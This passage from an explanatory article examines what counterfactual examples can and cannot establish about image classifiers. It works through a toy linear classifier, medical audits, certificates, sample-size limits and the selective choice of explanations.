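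The simple grid beat the concepts and did about as well overall as the counterfactuals, although people who saw counterfactuals identified some of the features more accurately. This result is discouraging for generated examples because the conditions suited them, with simple images and counterfactuals that came from the classifier's own computation. The grid's success depends on a collection in which the features vary fairly independently. Sorting the toy training points by score would not show whether shape or brightness mattered more.

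Even people who find a flaw may not draw the right conclusion from it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants considered a classifier fit for use even though they knew it was biased. The repair tests with simulated users do not cover this problem.

### Audits by medical experts

In medicine, the people looking at the examples can be experts who know which features ought to matter. DeGrave and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, generated counterfactuals for five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. Dermatologists described how the versions of each image differed. Like dermatologists, the classifiers responded to the lesion's pigmentation, but they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

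A group at Google led by Oran Lang took a similar approach with StylEx in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024). They studied eight prediction tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. A panel of experts from several fields interpreted the changes StylEx made to the images. Some were known clinical signs, some reflected how the data was produced rather than any disease, and others were plausible signs that doctors had not described before.

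The experts' descriptions are hypotheses about the classifier, as was the link DiDAE found between railway track and the label "freight car". Some are easy to check without a generator. To test the influence of colour balance, one can shift the colours of real photographs by a fixed amount and count how often the classifier's answer changes. For a supposed new sign of disease, changing the sign in the images tests whether the classifier uses it, but only measurements on real patients can show whether it is related to the disease.

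## What examples can and cannot establish about a model

Suppose a generator explains the toy query (2, 2) with the counterfactual (0.9, 0.9), which the classifier puts in class B. The table below lists conclusions people could draw from this one example, from weakest to strongest. Only the weakest needs no further evidence.

| Conclusion | What the example leaves open | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
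| The classifier puts this input in B | Nothing, if the right classifier received the right input | Running the classifier |
| No closer input changes the answer | Whether the search missed one | A proof that covers every closer input |
| The classifier uses the background | Which of the two changes mattered | An input in which only the background changes |
| It does so for most inputs | Whether this input is unusual | A random sample of inputs |
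| It has no other shortcut | Whether the search could have found one | A search that is known to find such flaws |
| It computes brightness as a separate step | Which of many possible calculations it performs | Evidence from inside the network |

### Single classifications

The weakest conclusion is an existence claim, meaning that at least one input has a certain property. Running the classifier proves it, because the score is 0.9 + 3 · 0.9 − 4 = −0.4, which means B. The proof assumes that the classifier received exactly the input people are looking at and that this classifier makes the real decisions.

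Either premise can fail. Saving a generated image as a file rounds its pixel values, which may undo a faint change. Loading the saved image and classifying it again shows whether the rounding affected the result.

An outside auditor with no direct access to the model must also assume that the answers and explanations come from that model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who sends inputs to a company and receives the model's answers and explanations. If the company produces all of these with a different model, the auditor cannot tell. They suggest that the company give its model to a trusted third party, who would then answer the auditor's questions.

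### Distances

A counterfactual also limits how far away the decision boundary can be. The answer changes from A to B somewhere on the straight line from the query to (0.9, 0.9), so the boundary is at most 1.56 from the query. Bisecting the line lowers this limit to 1.41, the distance to (1, 1). The true distance is 1.26, but neither limit rules out a much smaller distance. If the classifier had the small pocket of class B around (1.8, 1.8), the boundary would be 0.18 away, and (0.9, 0.9) would still be a valid counterfactual.

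To show that the boundary is at least a certain distance away, one needs a certificate, a mathematical proof that no input within that distance changes the answer. The simplest kind uses a limit on how steep the score can be. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, then

distance to the boundary ≥ |score of the query| / L

For the toy classifier, the smallest such L is the length of its weights, √10, or about 3.16. The certificate is then 4/3.16 = 1.26, the exact distance. For a neural network, the smallest L that can be proved is usually much larger than the true one. If the best provable value here were 10, the certificate would be 0.4, and the certificate and counterfactual together would place the boundary at a distance between 0.4 and 1.41.

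Yadav and colleagues point out that checking a counterfactual's class takes one call to the model, but checking that no closer point changes the answer is computationally hard for some kinds of model. They propose drawing random points that are closer to the original input than the counterfactual is. If one of these points has a different class from the original input, it becomes the new counterfactual, and the search continues within the smaller distance.

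This procedure can only lower the upper limit. In the toy example, the pocket fills about 0.6% of the area within 1.26 of the query, so at least one of 500 random points would probably land in it. In 3,072 dimensions instead of two, a pocket with the same radius would fill less than 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of the corresponding volume. Random samples would never land in it, so finding no closer counterfactual among them would be very weak evidence that none exists.

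### Whether the classifier uses a feature

Yadav and colleagues call a classifier sensitive to a feature if some pair of inputs differs only in that feature and gets different answers. The pair (2, 2) and (0.9, 0.9) doesn't qualify, because both features change. Keane and Smyth found that real neighbours usually differ from the query in many features, so they seldom qualify either.

We can see what goes wrong without such a pair by comparing the toy classifier again with the one that has its weights swapped. We call the original the background classifier and the other, whose score is 3·x1 + x2 − 4, the shape classifier.

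| Input | What it is | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | Query | 4, A | 4, A |
| (1, 1) | Boundary sample | 0, tie | 0, tie |
| (0.9, 0.9) | Realistic counterfactual | −0.4, B | −0.4, B |
| (2.3, 2.2) | Similar example | 4.9, A | 5.1, A |
| (0.8, 0.7) | Nearest unlike neighbour | −1.1, B | −0.9, B |
| (2, 0.6) | Query with only brightness lowered | −0.2, B | 2.6, A |
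| (0.6, 2) | Query with only shape lowered | 2.6, A | −0.2, B |

The two classifiers give the same score at every point on the data line, so no realistic counterfactual, prototype or boundary sample can distinguish them. They also assign the same class to each of the four training points, where their scores differ by only 0.2.

There are many more classifiers like these. Every score of the form

4·x1 − 4 + c · (x2 − x1)

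equals 4t − 4 at the point (t, t), whatever the value of c. Setting c = 3 gives the background classifier, c = 1 gives the shape classifier, and c = 0 gives one that ignores the background completely. All values of c between −8 and 20 put the four training points in the right class. Examples on the data line provide no information about c, and c is exactly what someone looking for the shortcut wants to know.

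Changing one feature at a time distinguishes the two classifiers. Starting from the query, the background classifier reaches a tie when brightness falls by 1.33 or shape falls by 4. For the shape classifier, the numbers are reversed.

If the explainer has already produced (0.9, 0.9), two more classifications are enough. Restoring the query's brightness gives (0.9, 2), and restoring its shape gives (2, 0.9). Both classifiers put both points in A, so both changes were necessary for the new answer. The scores show which change mattered more. For the background classifier, restoring brightness raises the score by 3.3 and restoring shape by only 1.1. For the shape classifier, the two increases are reversed.

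### The cost of changing one feature

All of these tests use points away from the data line, such as (2, 0.6), which would probably count as adversarial by the definition of Vaeth and colleagues. Testing away from the line matters for two reasons. If shape and brightness always rise and fall together in practice, both classifiers will give the same answers, and the shortcut will do no harm until the data change. A real network's response to such an unfamiliar image may also have little to do with how it classifies ordinary ones.

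*Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that race, gender and class are often so closely linked that changing one without the others produces an unrealistic person. But an audit for discrimination still has to separate them to show which one the model responds to.

A test that starts close to the boundary can stay closer to the data. The semi-factual (1.1, 1.1) has a score of 0.4 under both classifiers. Lowering its brightness by 0.14 gives (1.1, 0.96), which the background classifier puts in B and the shape classifier puts in A. This point is only a tenth as far from the data line as (2, 0.6), and hardly farther from it than the training points are. With photographs, however, almost any faint change this close to the boundary may alter the answer, so a changed answer for a single photograph is weak evidence.

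### How strongly it uses the feature

Sensitivity, as Yadav and colleagues define it, is another existence claim, and a weak one, because one pair is enough to prove it. Both toy classifiers are sensitive to both features. Yadav and colleagues measure the strength of the effect by the share of pairs with different answers. Suppose that shape and brightness can each be anything from 0 to 3, and that each pair has one random shape and two random levels of brightness. The answers then differ for 38% of the pairs under the background classifier and 11% under the shape classifier. These percentages depend on the chosen range, and most of the pairs are far from the data line.

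For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual can replace this sampling. The smallest change to an input that gives a different answer, measured by straight-line distance, is always in the direction of the weights. This change is (1.6, 0.8) for the background classifier and (0.8, 1.6) for the shape classifier, so it shows which feature counts for more in each. Yadav and colleagues prove that one such counterfactual query is enough to determine whether a linear classifier is sensitive to a feature.

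The result depends on knowing that the classifier is linear. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, where almost nothing is known about the classifier. They start with all the functions that give the observed answer for the query, then keep only those that also have the same explanation. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, and they measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can match random labels.

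By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if the classifier could be any differentiable function, because such a function can bend sharply enough to pass through one more required value and still do almost anything elsewhere. They become informative if there is a known limit on how steep the function can be, which the certificate also required.

A counterfactual rules out every function that would classify that one input differently, whether or not the remaining functions are simpler. For an existence claim, then, Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that explanations of this kind are meaningless unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation holds in a whole neighbourhood. But the theorem does undermine inferences from one input to how the model classifies nearby inputs, which most readers of a counterfactual make without noticing.

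### From one input to its neighbours

A later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), describes what people assume when they take that step. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and suggests that she increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years. In doing so, she assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns a little more. She may also assume that the same advice applies to similar applicants.

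A counterfactual does not establish that acting on it will change the model's decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a model that favours people who have been in their job for two to four years but not those who have stayed for five or more. Someone advised to stay longer could stay too long. Changing one feature can also change another. For example, moving to a better-paid job raises an applicant's income but resets their time with their current employer.

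The toy classifier shows how each assumption can hold or fail:

- **Going further in the same direction.** Lowering either feature of (0.9, 0.9) keeps it in B. But a counterfactual at the edge of the pocket around (1.8, 1.8) returns to A if both features fall to 1.7.
- **Small differences in the counterfactual.** Both features of (0.9, 0.9) can rise by anything less than 0.1 without changing its class.
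- **Similar queries.** Lowering brightness to 0.6 puts the query in B. The same edit leaves its neighbour (2.3, 2.2) in A, with a score of 0.1.

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides a counterfactual should also state where it holds, in what they call an explanation card. Their sample card explains a decision tree, a model that applies a series of simple tests, trained on German credit data. The card advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks, and says the advice holds for any larger amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account. It says housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job might. It also says that applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same advice.

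Such statements are much easier to derive from a decision tree, which divides the inputs into boxes, than from an image network. A claim like "Other loans make no difference" is also easy to verify when the inputs are named variables, but a photograph has no list of such variables to check. For images, the practical alternative is to test the claim on a sample.

### General claims and the rule of three

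Suppose the claim is that removing a certain background changes the classifier's answer in nearly all photographs of a class. Someone makes this edit in n randomly chosen photographs, and the answer changes every time. If the edit really failed for a share p of all such photographs, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. One can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share of failures is below 3/n:

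| Photographs tested without a failure | Upper limit on the share of failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for such small samples. It shows that a single counterfactual provides little information about other inputs. The calculation by Yadav and colleagues for random testing has the same form. An auditor needs on the order of (1/ε) · log(1/δ) pairs to detect, with probability at least 1 − δ, sensitivity that affects a share ε of pairs.

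A sample can still be useful when the edit doesn't always change the classifier's answer. If it changes the answer in 90 of 100 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 82% to 95%, which may be all an auditor needs to know.

The photographs have to be independent. A thousand slightly different versions of one photograph are closer to a sample of one than to a sample of a thousand. Consecutive images from a random walk, such as the one in Bayes-TrEx, also resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. If a program tries a thousand edits and reports the most effective one, some of that edit's success may be luck, so it needs to be tested on photographs that were not used in the search.

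The limit of 3/n also applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample, which for synthetic images is the generator's distribution. Suppose again that the true members of class A are the objects with a shape value above 1. A perfect generator for the toy data could supply 3,000 random points on the data line, and the background classifier would label all of them correctly. Its error rate on such points is therefore below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. If one in fifty objects in actual use measured (2, 0.5), an A in front of a dark background, the error rate in use would be at least 2%, twenty times the limit. Generating more points on the line would lower the limit, but it would still apply only to points on the line.

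For similar reasons, Wachter and colleagues expected large-scale statistics to be better at uncovering systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions, such as those their method produces. The two work well together because an example can suggest which feature to test, and statistics can then show how often that feature matters.

### Claims of absence

It is much harder to support the claim that a classifier doesn't use race than the claim that it does. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In their experiment with law students, the counterfactuals changed the race of the black students but not of the white ones. Someone who saw only the white students' explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the network used race.

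A search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer can leave out a feature that the classifier uses. When the toy search minimises the sum of the changes, the closest boundary point is (2, 0.67), where shape is unchanged even though it has a weight of 1. If the search minimised straight-line distance instead and the classifier were known to be linear, an unchanged feature would have to have a weight of zero. For example, the closest boundary point for the score 4·x1 − 4 is then (1, 2), and the unchanged brightness shows that its weight is zero.

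Without such knowledge, no finite number of queries can prove that a feature never affects the model. Yadav and colleagues can guarantee detection only when the share of affected pairs is above a chosen threshold ε, so they may miss a feature that affects a smaller share.

Their experiments include a decision tree that predicts credit defaults and uses a person's sex in 20 of its 1,030 nodes. Random testing needed 905 queries on average to detect this. If every query had the same chance of success, an auditor who stopped after 300 would have found nothing 72% of the time. A method that followed the tree's decision paths needed only 54 queries on average, so the strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful search depends on the search method.

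The missing premise is therefore that the search would have found the flaw if it were there. Tests with planted flaws can supply it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a classifier has a shortcut of some kind, and the search never raises false alarms. If it finds 80% of planted shortcuts and then finds nothing in this classifier, the chance of a shortcut falls to about 8%:

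0.3 · 0.2 / (0.3 · 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.08

If the search finds only 20% of planted shortcuts, the chance falls to 26%. The calculation holds only if natural shortcuts are as easy to find as planted ones. The auditor learns nothing from it about shortcuts the generator cannot draw, because their detection rate is zero.

### Claims about mechanism

A counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts, such as income, but doesn't explain the model's internal logic. Even a series of counterfactuals doesn't show that a network "has a brightness detector" or "first finds the animal and then looks at its ears". Those are claims about how the network computes its answers, which Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided making.

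The background classifier's score can be computed in at least two ways:

- Multiply brightness by 3, add shape and subtract 4.
- Compute the average m = (x1 + x2)/2 and the difference d = x2 − x1, then compute 4m + d − 4.

Both versions give x1 + 3·x2 − 4 for every input, realistic or not, but only the one that starts by multiplying brightness handles brightness as a separate quantity. Classifying every possible input would not reveal which version was running, so more or better examples would not help.

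Yadav and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Queries can test a property only if any two models that produce the same output for every input either both have the property or both lack it. Sensitivity to a feature meets this condition, but having a brightness detector doesn't.

A researcher has to look inside the network to support a claim about its mechanism. They could record a unit's activity while varying a picture's brightness, then alter that activity directly and see whether the network's answer changes as predicted. Neighbours retrieved by embedding provide some internal evidence, because they show which inputs the network represents similarly at one layer, but they don't show which of the inputs' shared properties the later layers use.

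### Choosing which counterfactual to show

One query has many valid counterfactuals, and they can give opposite impressions of the classifier. For the toy query, every point with x1 + 3·x2 below 4 is valid. Someone can show (0.9, 0.9), which looks like an ordinary member of class B, to reassure people about the classifier, or (2, 0.6), where only the background has changed, to criticise it.

The choice remains even under a stricter definition. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactuals that give necessary reasons for a decision from those that give sufficient ones. Necessary reasons are short and informative but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but there can be very many of them.

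Which counterfactual is closest depends on how one compares changes in different features. Barocas and colleagues describe two lenders who each set the scale from their own data. One treats an extra $5,000 of income as equivalent to another year in the job, while the other requires $10,000. This difference alone could lead them to give the same applicant different advice. Searching for the changes that are easiest to make can also hide that a decision depended mainly on something nobody can change, such as race.

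Barocas and colleagues argue that this freedom gives power to whoever provides the explanation. For example, a lender has to decide which interest rate the counterfactual should aim for, and could pick the one that earns it the most. Showing applicants many counterfactuals, or letting them try out changes themselves, would limit this power. But people could use enough counterfactuals to reconstruct the model, which companies usually want to keep secret.

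Besides selecting examples, a company could tamper with the model itself. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that models can be trained to give misleading counterfactuals.

The selection problem also arises in research papers, in a milder form, because a method may produce thousands of images and only a few fit on a page. Researchers can help readers tell whether a striking image is typical by fixing the selection rule in advance, including some images chosen at random, and reporting how many attempts failed.

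### Why an existence claim may be enough

People who use counterfactuals for auditing can accept most of these limits and reply that they rarely need the stronger claims. Kelly and colleagues want to know whether a small change unrelated to disease can make a classifier report disease. One such change shows that it can, even if the change isn't realistic, typical or the smallest possible, and even if nobody knows how the network computed its answer.

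One example can be enough when an audit tests a rule that allows no exceptions. If a hospital requires that pen marks on an X-ray never affect the diagnosis, a single pair of images with and without the marks can show that a network breaks the rule. The hospital can check the result by running the network on both images.

But the rule has to specify which changes must not alter the answer. For every photograph they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a barely visible change that did alter it, so a rule covering all harmless changes would probably fail every ordinary network and give the hospital no reason to prefer one over another. Bender and colleagues add that even a realistic change can exploit a local quirk of the classifier. To decide which violations deserve attention, the auditor needs to know how often they occur, which again requires a sample.

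Approving a network also takes more examples than rejecting one. One X-ray on which pen marks change the diagnosis disproves the claim that they never do. To show with 95% confidence that they change it in fewer than 1% of cases, the auditor would have to add marks to about 300 randomly chosen X-rays from the hospital and find no change in any diagnosis.
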